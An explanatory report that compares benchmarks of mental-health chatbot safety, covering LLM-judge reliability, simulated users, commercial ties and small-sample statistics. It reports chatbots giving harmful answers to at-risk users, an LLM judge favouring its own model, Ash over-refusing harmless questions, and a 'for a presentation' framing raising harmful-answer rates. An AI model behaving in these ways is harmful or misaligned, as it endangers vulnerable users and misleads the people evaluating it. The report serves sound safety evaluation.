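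*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) describes a more careful test. The team simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it, for a total of 1,350 ratings across the five dimensions. Four language models then judged the same conversations using the same rubric.

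The clinicians' inter-rater reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. In the study's figures, comparing the three clinicians two at a time gives 1,350 pairs of ratings, and the two ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 17%. If the clinicians had given out the same mix of ratings at random, about 72% of the pairs would have differed. They therefore had 17/72, or about 0.23, of the disagreement expected by chance, and alpha is 1 minus this fraction, or 0.77. Alpha works for any number of graders, and researchers often treat 0.70 as good enough.

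The main LLM judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' majority rating. When the team added it to the group as another rater, the group's reliability was 0.76, almost the same as before. This suggests that the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would. The 0.81 doesn't show that it was better than a clinician, because a majority rating smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than any one person's rating.

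The judge underestimated risk in 4.5% of its 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians and overestimated it in 3.9%. These rates are low partly because most ratings weren't for serious harm. Clinicians gave the worst rating 322 times, and the judge gave a milder one in 61 of those cases (19%). The four judges identified between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that the majority rated seriously harmful. A test that misses about one in five of the worst results is useful, but it isn't enough to declare a chatbot safe.

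When clinicians disagreed with each other, they most often split between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The rubric's structure contributes to this, because a different answer to a single question can change the best rating to the worst.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which led the development of VERA-MH, and they had trained together. Bentley acknowledges that this may have raised their agreement. It probably helps explain why they agreed so much more than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, although the very specific questions must also have helped. It's easier to agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on how good its answer was, but the clinicians may then be agreeing on a narrower question.

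The ratings also support one of mPACT's main findings, that chatbots usually notice signs of risk but often don't ask about them. Only 1.5% of clinicians' ratings on detection were for missing the risk altogether, but 53.3% of their ratings on confirming risk were for serious failures to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

### MindEval and the quality of therapy

MindEval, the benchmark that Sword Health published in late 2025, has a similar design but a different aim. It tests how well a model conducts a therapy conversation. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five dimensions:

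- clinical accuracy and competence
- ethical and professional conduct
- assessment and response, or how well the model understands the patient and adapts
- the therapeutic relationship
- communication problems specific to AI, such as wordiness and invented facts

Pombal and colleagues checked the judge against four psychologists, who graded 60 conversations in which three models had each treated the same 20 patients. For each patient, they compared how the graders ranked each pair of models. The judge matched the psychologists' average ranking 67% of the time. Individual psychologists matched the average of their colleagues 59% to 68% of the time, and guessing would match about 50% of the time. The judge therefore did as well as a psychologist, which is close to the limit for software because the experts themselves disagree, but it still ranked a third of the pairs differently.

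The team then tested 12 models with 50 simulated patients each. Every model did best on ethical conduct and worst on AI-specific communication, so the table shows these two dimensions alongside the average of all five.

| Model | Average of all five | Ethical conduct | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.58 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 4.35 | 2.94 |
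| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.51 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 3.48 | 4.12 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.43 | 4.18 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.35 | 4.01 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.05 | 3.96 | 2.52 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.86 | 3.95 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 2.45 | 2.80 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 2.16 | 2.31 | 1.75 |

Newer models have superseded all 12, so the scores don't show how well today's chatbots perform. The patterns may still apply. Bigger models weren't always better, and scores fell considerably when conversations grew from 20 turns to 40. The psychologists complained that models wrote too much and solved the patient's problems without asking for the patient's own ideas. One model offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, which a psychologist thought could leave the patient unable to choose.

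The choice of judge affected the results too. Pombal and colleagues normally used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but when they used GPT-5 instead, its own ranking as a clinician improved in 72% of conversations, by an average of 1.58 places. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not favour itself. Most of the overall order stayed the same when the judge changed, but a small lead could depend on which company's model did the grading. VERA-MH's developers suggest pooling several judges' results for this reason.

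### Can software play a person at risk?

A grader can only assess the conversation that took place. If the simulated user behaves unlike a real person, even a perfect grader won't measure how the chatbot responds to real people.

Bentley's team asked the clinicians to rate the simulated users' realism from 1 to 5. The average was 3.4 for how the users presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Clinicians said the users repeated themselves, and the team has since changed the software to reduce this.

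A more important problem for a comparison with mPACT is that the simulated users didn't seem to follow their instructions to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing. Most mismatches were by one level, but a user meant to hint at danger might still speak fairly openly. VERA-MH therefore can't yet show reliably how chatbots handle subtle risk signals, mPACT's main subject. The judge also seemed to agree less with clinicians when users were less open or at lower risk, though these groups were small.

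MindEval's simulated patients were too cooperative, sharing their feelings quickly and accepting suggestions at once. To check their realism, Pombal and colleagues had ten psychologists play some of the same patients, and compared 432 of their messages with messages from language models. The models wrote more like the psychologists when given the full instructions than when given simpler ones. But psychologists wrote most of the messages in which a patient hesitated or declined to engage. Testing a chatbot only on willing patients doesn't show how it responds when someone refuses to call a crisis line.

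Safety rules inside the models can also interfere with grading. Pombal and colleagues planned to grade crisis management but dropped it because the models either consistently responded safely or refused to engage with unsafe content. MindEval therefore excludes imminent self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

Clinicians don't play users perfectly either. Belli and colleagues point out that people write to chatbots more directly than they talk to therapists, so clinicians used to therapy may misjudge what is realistic. By the same reasoning, a clinician who plays a user in mPACT may write more like a therapy patient than a chatbot user. There is no agreed standard for judging the realism of users played by clinicians or by software. Comparing both with real conversations, with the users' consent, would test realism better than asking clinicians for their impressions.

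### Where judges are too lenient

Judges seem to do worse when danger depends on context. Wang and colleagues compared their judge, a Claude model, with a clinical expert on 628 ratings of answers about eating disorders. The two chose the same risk level 74% of the time. The judge underestimated risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%.

The overall weighted kappa was 0.77, but agreement varied widely by topic. It was 0.80 for excessive focus on the body, which is often clear from the answer's wording. It was lower for helping users hide symptoms (0.62) and stereotyped views of eating disorders (0.54), where the problem often lies in what the user asked.

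The comparison wasn't quite even, because the judge had the user's question as well as the answer, while the expert had only the answer. Some of their disagreements may reflect this difference rather than an error by the judge, especially on subjects where the question matters. With only one expert, the team also couldn't tell whether the judge was lenient or the expert was strict.

*IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of answers to clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, found a similar weakness. Experts agreed well on whether answers were accurate (0.78) and complete (0.75), and LLM judges came close to that level. On safety, the experts' agreement was only 0.16, too low to establish how accurate the judges were. Even so, the judges' errors leaned in one direction, since both gave the answers much higher safety marks than the experts did.

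Leniency matters less when the aim is to compare chatbots. If an LLM judge overrates the safety of two versions of a chatbot equally, it can still identify the safer one. A developer can therefore reasonably use the judge to check whether an update helped, but using the same score to tell the public that the chatbot is safe would be much harder to justify.

### Dividing the work

Software is best suited to repetitive checks with a clear answer, such as whether a chatbot asked about suicide or gave a specific crisis resource. It is also consistent. When each of Bentley's software judges graded the same conversations five times, its reliability was between 0.92 and 0.98. Clinicians are still needed to decide what to check and to notice failures that nobody anticipated.

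Developers could also game VERA-MH, because its personas and rubric are public, although it generates new conversations each time. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* (Mathew), by Spring Health's chief product officer, reports that the company's AI scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, then 82 after the team worked on weaknesses the test had exposed. Both scores were higher than those of general-purpose chatbots. The improvement may well be real, since the team added better guidance for users waiting to reach a clinician. But Spring Health helped write the test, which gives it an advantage in passing. The single score also seems inconsistent with the VERA-MH concept paper, which called it unwise to reduce safety to one number.

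Several teams already divide the work between people and software. Rein and colleagues had clinicians and crisis counsellors do the writing and LLM judges do the checking. Pucci and colleagues relied mainly on automatic analysis, but also had a clinician review the four combinations of user and request evenly, which revealed problems with the count of refusals.

mpathic could do something similar. VERA-MH's judging step also works on existing conversations, so an LLM judge could grade mPACT's role plays and mpathic could measure how often it agrees with the clinicians. This would save only the grading time, because clinicians would still have to play the users. It would, however, test mpathic's claim that software misses what clinicians see.

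If the judge did well enough, clinicians could concentrate on the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations include a seriously harmful answer. A judge that catches 80% of them, about as good as Bentley's, would flag those 80 and perhaps 40 harmless conversations. Clinicians who read only the 120 flagged conversations would correct the false alarms but miss the 20 harmful conversations the judge didn't flag. If they also read 100 of the other 880 at random, they would expect to find about two of those 20, enough to show that the judge misses some but too few to estimate how many. They would learn more by reading extra conversations in which the user only hinted at danger, where the judge is probably weakest.

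## How far can the mPACT rankings be trusted?

The patterns mPACT found across all the models are easier to trust than its rankings. mpathic's launch material contains no scores, margins or failure rates, and mpathic may have customers among the companies whose models it compares.

### mpathic's customers

mpathic discloses in a press release that it works for AI laboratories, and says it applies "the same methodology and clinical standards regardless of commercial relationship". Axios reported more bluntly, under the label "Reality check", that leading laboratories pay mpathic, a for-profit company, to help improve their models.

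mpathic does not name these customers. According to GeekWire's *Seattle startup uses clinical expertise to make AI models safer* (2026), the company confirmed only that it works with leading developers serving tens of millions of users. When it announced its expansion in February, mpathic (2026) quoted praise from "a Fortune 100 AI lab". That description fits Google's parent company, Alphabet, but also Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google is a customer, or whether Anthropic is, whose model came first in two of the three benchmarks.

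Hester, whose firm invested in mpathic, credits the company's shift towards serving model developers with fivefold quarter-over-quarter growth at the end of 2025. mpathic therefore has a financial reason not to embarrass these customers, but also to report that every model needs more help from clinicians, which it sells. The published results show no obvious sign of either bias.

Using the same standards for everyone would prevent favouritism in the grading, but a customer could still gain an advantage. Hundreds of mpathic's clinicians created evaluation datasets for one developer, covering several kinds of risk, and mpathic also sells training data. A model trained on such data would learn what mpathic's clinicians consider a good answer, so it could do well when they graded it, even if they were fair.

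The model might really be safer, but some of its lead could come from having learned mpathic's idea of good care. Spring Health's AI had a similar advantage on VERA-MH, which the company helped write. To settle the question, mpathic would have to disclose which of the developers it ranked had bought data, and whether the same clinicians worked on the benchmark.

### Who can check the results

mpathic promises accountability through "qualified-access data and transparent evaluation". The press release doesn't explain who qualifies, who decides, or whether the data include whole conversations. It also doesn't explain whether people who get access may publish what they find. Without that right, an outsider could discover a serious error and be unable to tell anyone.

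Other benchmarks are more open than mPACT. OpenAI released MentalHealthBench as an open benchmark in September 2026. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues describe a public platform where users can trace an overall score back to the conversations behind it. mpathic could allow a useful check without publishing its scenarios. For example, it could give independent clinicians a random sample of conversations, with the models' names removed, and publish how often their labels matched the originals.

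The press release relies instead on endorsements from eight outside specialists, at institutions including Stanford, Yale and Berkeley. They praise the realistic conversations and the role of clinicians at every stage. Kara Emery of New York University says mPACT is the only existing standard she would trust for this purpose. The endorsements are good evidence that people who know the field find the design sensible. However, none of the eight mentions repeating a test, regrading a conversation or examining the scores, so their endorsements support the method but not the rankings.

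### Whether the chatbots "avoid harm"

According to the headline of the press release, leading chatbots "Avoid Harm, but Still Need More Support for High Risk Conversations". The text below it makes a weaker claim, that the models "generally" avoided harmful responses. They did worse at this in conversations about eating disorders, which mpathic thinks suggests "serious limitations in current approaches to safety". In conversations about misinformation, models could gradually encourage risky decisions.

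mpathic also warns that even the best models can fail in individual conversations. The failures that GeekWire describes are not borderline cases. They include dangerous information for a suicidal user and instructions for hiding a symptom of an eating disorder. The headline is therefore a fair description of a typical answer about suicide, but a poor description of the whole benchmark. Without failure rates, "generally" could mean 99% of answers or 85%.

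Whether a model seems to avoid harm also depends on the questions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models alongside Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers used 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. They asked each model each question 100 times, and an LLM judged whether the answers were harmful.

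On the 30 questions, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 29% of the time about suicide and self-harm and 54% about eating disorders. In mPACT, it was the best model at avoiding harm in conversations about suicide. Both results could be right, because the 30 questions probe for harmful content, while an mPACT role play imitates a person in difficulty. The comparison does support one of mPACT's main findings: all six general-purpose models gave more harmful answers about eating disorders than about suicide and self-harm.

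ImpactBench, which covers many more aspects of life than mental health, found the opposite of mpathic's headline contrast. Across 48,540 simulated conversations, its ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. ImpactBench counts discouraging users from thinking for themselves as harm, so it will find far more harm than a test that checks mainly for dangerous advice.

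### Which versions of the models

The three models that mpathic named in the suicide and eating disorder results came from different tiers of their companies' ranges. GPT-5.2 was a flagship model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a mid-range model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a faster, cheaper alternative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro had ranked first of 12 models in a Sword Health test five months before mPACT came out. Flash's weakness with subtle signals in mPACT may therefore be weak evidence of how Google's best model would perform. Flash was still a reasonable choice if mpathic wanted to test a model that many people use, but mpathic didn't explain the selection in its launch material.

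A stronger model isn't always better at this kind of task. AttuneBench, a leaderboard whose main test used 200 conversations per model, ranked Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 above the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its top six models were within 1.5 points of one another, so their ranks alone would exaggerate the differences between them. The day before mPACT's launch, the leaderboard included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all newer than the models in mpathic's results.

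The launch material also omits the settings and whether the clinicians used the consumer apps or the programming interfaces other companies use to access the same models. Transluce obtained special access from three developers to study how the apps and interfaces differ. An app's safeguards may also be unreliable. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page published by the maker of another app, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

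Stamatis and colleagues describe their test setup more fully. They used the models' programming interfaces, gave no extra instructions in most tests, and set the temperature, which controls how much answers vary, to 0.7. Readers can therefore tell that the results apply to the bare models and not to ChatGPT or other finished products.

Some settings may matter less than others. In *K-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of high-risk conversations, extra reasoning before an answer did not improve models' handling of risk on average. But readers can't judge which differences in settings matter in mPACT until mpathic discloses the settings it used.

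### How easily an order can change

Even with fixed settings, a model can give different kinds of answers to the same question. When Stamatis and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for advice about having suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 80 of 100 attempts. In the other 20, it acknowledged the question but redirected the user without giving the advice. A tester who asked only once would have had a one in five chance of being redirected, and mPACT's longer conversations leave more room for variation.

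Small changes in the user's wording can also affect how the models rank. After each of the 30 questions, Stamatis and colleagues added that the request was for a presentation. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this remark.

| Model | Question alone | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 33.5% |
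| Kimi K2 | 25.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% |

DeepSeek V3 fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to third. Each figure comes from about 3,000 answers, so these shifts are too large to be due to chance. mPACT might therefore have ranked the models differently with another equally reasonable set of scenarios, especially those with similar scores.

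The scoring adds more uncertainty. In ImpactBench, rankings changed with the choice of weights. mPACT's weights depend on how severe each scenario is, which may be hard to agree on. The clinicians in *K-Bench* agreed less about whether a risk was low, high or imminent than about whether there was a risk at all. If mpathic's clinicians had the same difficulty, another group of clinicians might have weighted the scenarios differently and put a different model first.

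### What 300 conversations can show

A model that gives no dangerous answers in 300 conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If it fails in 1% of conversations, its chance of getting through all 300 safely is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%.

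Dividing 3 by the number of conversations, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer. The limit is 1% for 300 conversations and 6% for 50.

It is unclear whether mPACT's 300 role plays are the number for each model or the total for all six, which would leave about 50 each. The role plays contain at least 3,000 user turns, but the answers within one conversation are closely related, so they don't count as 3,000 separate tests.

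The limits are higher for a model that failed at least once, as one model did in the suicide benchmark. One failure in 300 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and one in 50 with up to about 9%.

These differences are large at the scale of ChatGPT's use. Each week, roughly 1.5 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them received a dangerous answer, that would be 15,000 people a week, and 6% would be 90,000. These are the highest figures that a perfect test result could not rule out, assuming real conversations resemble the role plays, rather than estimates of what happens. The real number could be far smaller, particularly if the app's safeguards catch some failures.

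Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If two models were each tested in 50 conversations and both had a true failure rate of 9%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three failures nearly 40% of the time. One model might fail three times and the other six, making the second look twice as dangerous. With 300 conversations each, the same proportions would be 18 failures and 36, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Giving every model the same scenarios would make the comparison somewhat more precise, but 50 conversations each would still be too few to separate models that performed similarly.

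This affects the rankings much more than the general findings. For example, mpathic reports that nearly all the models struggled with subtle signals, and the evidence for that comes from all of them together.

### What 20,000 real conversations add

Stamatis and colleagues argue that tests with invented users should be combined with checks of real use. In their study, first published in January 2026 and since revised, they ran four existing tests and examined 20,000 conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to share their data for research.

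Ash's conversational model can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects signs of suicide risk or self-injury. To find cases that the classifier had missed, an LLM judge reviewed every conversation four times. It flagged 800 conversations, of which the classifier had already detected 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The conversational model had provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80, leaving three users without any. All three cases involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

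The reported failure rate is 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations. This makes the model look better than it should, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. The model failed in three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or nearly 4%.

The team also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the software had decided. Six involved suicide or self-injury, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. But Ash had few chances to fail, because most conversations carried no such risk. For users at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. For estimating that rate, 300 role plays about suicide can be more informative than a much larger sample of everyday use.

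Real conversations have the advantage of containing things a test writer might never invent. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for different feelings and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the conversational model used the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources.

The study only partly shows how well the ordinary tests predicted Ash's behaviour in use, because the tests and the audit measured different things. Three of the tests checked for unsafe content or whether the model refused unsafe requests, and the fourth checked how directly it answered questions about suicide. The audit checked whether a user at risk received crisis resources. Two of the tests were also too easy to be informative, since nearly every model passed them almost every time.

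The audit included only Ash, so it can't show whether general-purpose models that do well in tests are also safer in real use. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a crisis number doesn't make an answer adequate.

The commercial interest deserves the same scrutiny as mpathic's. Of Ash's answers to the 30 questions from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, 6.2% were harmful, a far lower rate than any other model's. But Ash was also very reluctant to answer harmless questions. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25% of attempts, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2. Some of its good results may therefore come from avoiding the subject. The authors raise this possibility themselves and publish enough detail for readers to see it.

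### What a regulator would need

Some US states already require chatbots to have a crisis protocol, according to Moen. A benchmark could help a regulator check whether such a protocol works, but a ranking would be of little use for this, because all six models could be unsafe or all could be good enough. The regulator would need a minimum standard, with serious failures reported separately so that good answers elsewhere couldn't offset them.

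A strict standard requires a large test. If the limit were one seriously harmful conversation in 1,000, a model would have to complete about 3,000 conversations without a seriously harmful one to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. At a minute per turn, the pace of MindEval's human role plays, conversations of 10 to 15 turns would take 500 to 750 hours for each model. Software would probably have to conduct most of them, and clinicians would have to check enough of them to establish how often the software missed something.

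The results would also need a margin of error. This is uncommon in benchmarks. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% used any statistical testing. ImpactBench repeats the judging and recalculates scores with different samples and weights to see whether the results hold. mpathic could do the same recalculations with the labels it already has.

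Agreement between graders matters, but a regulator would also need to know what they were agreeing on. Stanford HAI's *Stanford study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that Jafari and colleagues want developers to disclose both their reliability figures and the clinical approach behind their tests. Clinical approaches can conflict, so the regulator would have to choose between them openly.

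Someone other than the benchmark's owner should be able to inspect the conversations and publish the results. The owner would have to name its customers and disclose any training data it had sold them. Testers would need new scenarios for each round, so that developers couldn't prepare by using the old ones. They would also have to test the app that the public uses, record its version and settings, and repeat the test after significant updates.

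Finally, the regulator would need evidence that chatbots with better scores are safer for users. People with no stake in the products could provide some of that evidence by running an audit like Ash's on several chatbots tested on the same benchmark. If the models with the best scores also failed real users least often, the regulator would have a much stronger reason to rely on the test.

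## Do other evaluations and newer models bear the findings out?

Other evaluations support mPACT's general findings much better than its rankings. Several found that chatbots handle open statements about suicide better than less obvious dangers, and most found them weaker on at least some other conditions. Newer models handle obvious crises much better than older ones did. But a different model seems to lead each test, and all the models mpathic named now have successors.

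### Obvious and hidden danger

Chatbots were known to miss warning signs before mPACT. Common Sense Media published *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* in November 2025. Its researchers and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine tested four chatbots, mostly through teenagers' accounts. Two of the chatbots ran on models that mpathic later tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In short exchanges, the chatbots often gave appropriate, rather scripted answers to clear statements. In longer conversations, they missed symptoms that the testers spread over several messages. Some followed a side issue or attributed a psychiatric problem to a medical or lifestyle cause. Common Sense Media called the signs "missed breadcrumbs", and Nolan later used the same image for mPACT's misinformation findings. The tests have two models in common, so their agreement is better evidence about those models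 than about chatbots in general.

A much larger test followed on 31 August 2026. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants from eight developers, all released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood).

Many of these 157 users were deliberately difficult cases. LLM judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half, which Transluce identified during the work, are less clear-cut.

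On average, each variant had about 650 conversations of roughly 20 messages, ten from each side. The conversations were about as long as mPACT's role plays about suicide, but there were far more of them per model. Transluce also used the same user profiles with different models, which makes the comparison fairer. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the chats themselves.

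The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates come from difficult test cases, so they don't show how often ordinary users get such answers. Even so, a model that reinforces a delusion in a third of these conversations is a poor choice for someone losing touch with reality.

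Many of the remaining problems arose when a user asked for help with a task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when the details suggested it was about the user. In a few cases they helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most models did this too readily, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

Suppose a user mentions that they have lost their job and live alone with an old dog. Later they ask for a story about a man who loses his job, finds a new home for his dog and says goodbye to everyone he knows. The details match the user's life, so the model should ask about that before it writes anything. The user could still be a novelist, and a model that refused every sad story would be useless to writers.

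Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same answer. A model may urge the user to seek support and still write what they asked for. Such a model has evidently detected some danger but responded badly to it. This supports mpathic's decision to let graders record help and harm separately, because a test that only checked for a crisis line would pass such an answer.

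In another benchmark, Rein and colleagues found that models met 68.5% of the weighted criteria in multi-turn conversations and 74.2% in single exchanges. This is consistent with longer conversations being harder, but nearly all of the multi-turn conversations had only three user messages. The two groups also contained different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap.

*K-Bench* found that average scores barely changed with severity, from 96.8 out of 100 for low-severity cases to 96.4 for cases of imminent risk. This doesn't contradict mPACT, because severe cases aren't always obvious.

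*K-Bench* also separates judging a risk from exploring it (asking about the user's circumstances and sources of support). Across 125 model configurations, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploration, where individual scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Bentley's clinicians found much the same when they rated conversations for VERA-MH. Together, these results strongly support mpathic's claim that models can recognise distress and still fall short of what a clinician would do next.

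### Apps and developer interfaces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, which it used to compare their consumer apps with their developer interfaces. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners showing crisis resources.

This makes it somewhat less serious that mpathic's launch material doesn't specify whether its clinicians used the apps or the interfaces. If the two behave alike, the models' written answers should be similar in both. But a banner in the app could still help someone, and a grader who saw only the text would not credit the app for it.

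Developers had already removed GPT-4o and other older models from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through the developer interface, where they may have behaved differently. Some of the newer models' apparent improvement could come from this difference, although the gap between old and new models in reinforcing delusions is very large.

Transluce depended on the developers' cooperation, but it has published far more of its evidence than mpathic has. It released the conversations, more than a million judging results, the user profiles and the grading rules, so outsiders can regrade the conversations. It also published a template of its legal agreements with the three developers, so outsiders can see what terms the developers set.

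### Suicide compared with other conditions

Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* gives the clearest support for mPACT's finding that chatbots handle some subjects better than others. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca held hundreds of conversations with eight chatbots about 16 conditions. Most of the chatbots resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. On most other subjects, including eating disorders, substance use and postpartum depression, they gave detailed harmful information after very little prompting, even when the invented user was a minor.

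Schoene and Canca previously found a serious lack of safeguards for suicide and self-harm. Developers have evidently fixed much of this, and Schoene asks why they have not done the same for other conditions. Several developers have published policies for suicide and self-harm that do not explicitly cover many other conditions. This fits the idea that chatbots do poorly on eating disorders partly because developers have put less effort into them.

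Some chatbots were more cautious about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which Canca considers much more dangerous. A developer that planned its safeguards around each condition's severity would probably not have produced this pattern.

However, the Northeastern test measures something narrower than mPACT does. The researchers tried to obtain harmful information and counted a refusal as a success for the chatbot, while in mPACT a refusal could avoid harm and still be inadequate. Safeguards were more likely to fail when the user's intention was hidden, which agrees with mPACT's finding on subtle signals. But a researcher who disguises a request behaves somewhat differently from a vulnerable person who doesn't see the danger.

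Models' scores vary less by subject in *K-Bench*. Its 200 test cases cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, along with cases that involve no risk. Models did best on self-harm, with an average of 92.3, and worst on domestic violence, with 88.9. The four risk subjects do not include eating disorders, where mpathic found the largest problem.

ImpactBench suggests that some of the contrast depends on what a test counts as harm. According to MIT Media Lab, the models were commonly strong at supporting mental and emotional health, showing the desired behaviour in 79.1% of those evaluations. Yet in conversations about emotions, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking to them in only 1.7% of evaluations, and avoided pet names or terms of endearment in 13.3%. When giving emotional support, they also used language that might build dependence more often with teenagers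 than with adults.

These faults are different from dangerous advice, and specialists would not all classify them the same way. Judd and colleagues, for instance, count an invitation to continue the conversation as part of a good answer about suicide. ImpactBench counts soliciting further engagement as a fault because it can foster dependence, so the same closing question could raise a model's score on one test and lower it on the other.

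ImpactBench is also a stress test. Each simulated user has a hidden goal meant to draw out the fault being tested, and experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged that 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The benchmark's percentages therefore don't measure how often a typical user encounters these faults, but they do show that a model can comfort people well while overstepping in other ways.

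### No agreement on the best model

In mPACT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on two subjects and GPT-5.2 on the third. In *K-Bench*, which includes newer models, the leader also varied by subject. GPT-5.2 led on suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.5 on substance misuse, and Claude Fable 5 on domestic violence. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, but Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk.

GPT-5.2's lead on suicide is surprising because mpathic's evaluators thought it was not always proactive enough. One possible explanation is that *K-Bench* tested models in several configurations, some with instructions to behave therapeutically, and such instructions could prompt a model to ask questions it would otherwise leave out. *K-Bench* also used GPT-4o to play the user and grade the conversation, while mPACT used clinicians for both.

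*K-Bench* also has commercial ties. Two of its authors worked at Kivira Health when they did the research, and one has since moved to OpenAI. OpenAI's models ranked first in three of the four subjects. The judge was also an OpenAI model, although it matched the clinicians' agreed marks on 94.2% of the items in a validation sample.

The order was different again in *DistressBench*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, also from Meta, met 41.2%. In 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark. The ranking hardly changed when Rein and colleagues replaced all three LLM judges, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was sensitive to reply length.

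The order of many neighbouring models in the ranking could easily be due to chance. When Rein and colleagues recalculated the scores with thousands of random samples of the conversations, only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbours held up. They therefore grouped the models that couldn't be reliably separated, which sorted the 25 models into 12 bands, two of which contain seven models each.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) had the same difficulty. It uses 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. Three LLM judges graded 20 models, and the leading models were statistically tied.

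Northeastern University's results also partly conflict with mPACT's. Claude was the safest chatbot across the conditions tested, which agrees with mPACT's results on two of its three subjects. But Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet, whereas Grok 4.1 was one of the two worst models on misinformation in mPACT. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all failed 81% of the time in the Northeastern tests. A model may be good at refusing harmful requests but poor at questioning a mistaken belief, so a buyer who judged a chatbot on one of these abilities could be misled about the other.

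Models may also differ more in safety than in helpfulness. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the best and worst models on ImpactBench were 38.6 percentage points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points apart on showing desirable behaviour. If the same were true of mPACT, a composite score that gave credit for both could hide the differences that matter most to a person at risk.

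### OpenAI's own benchmark

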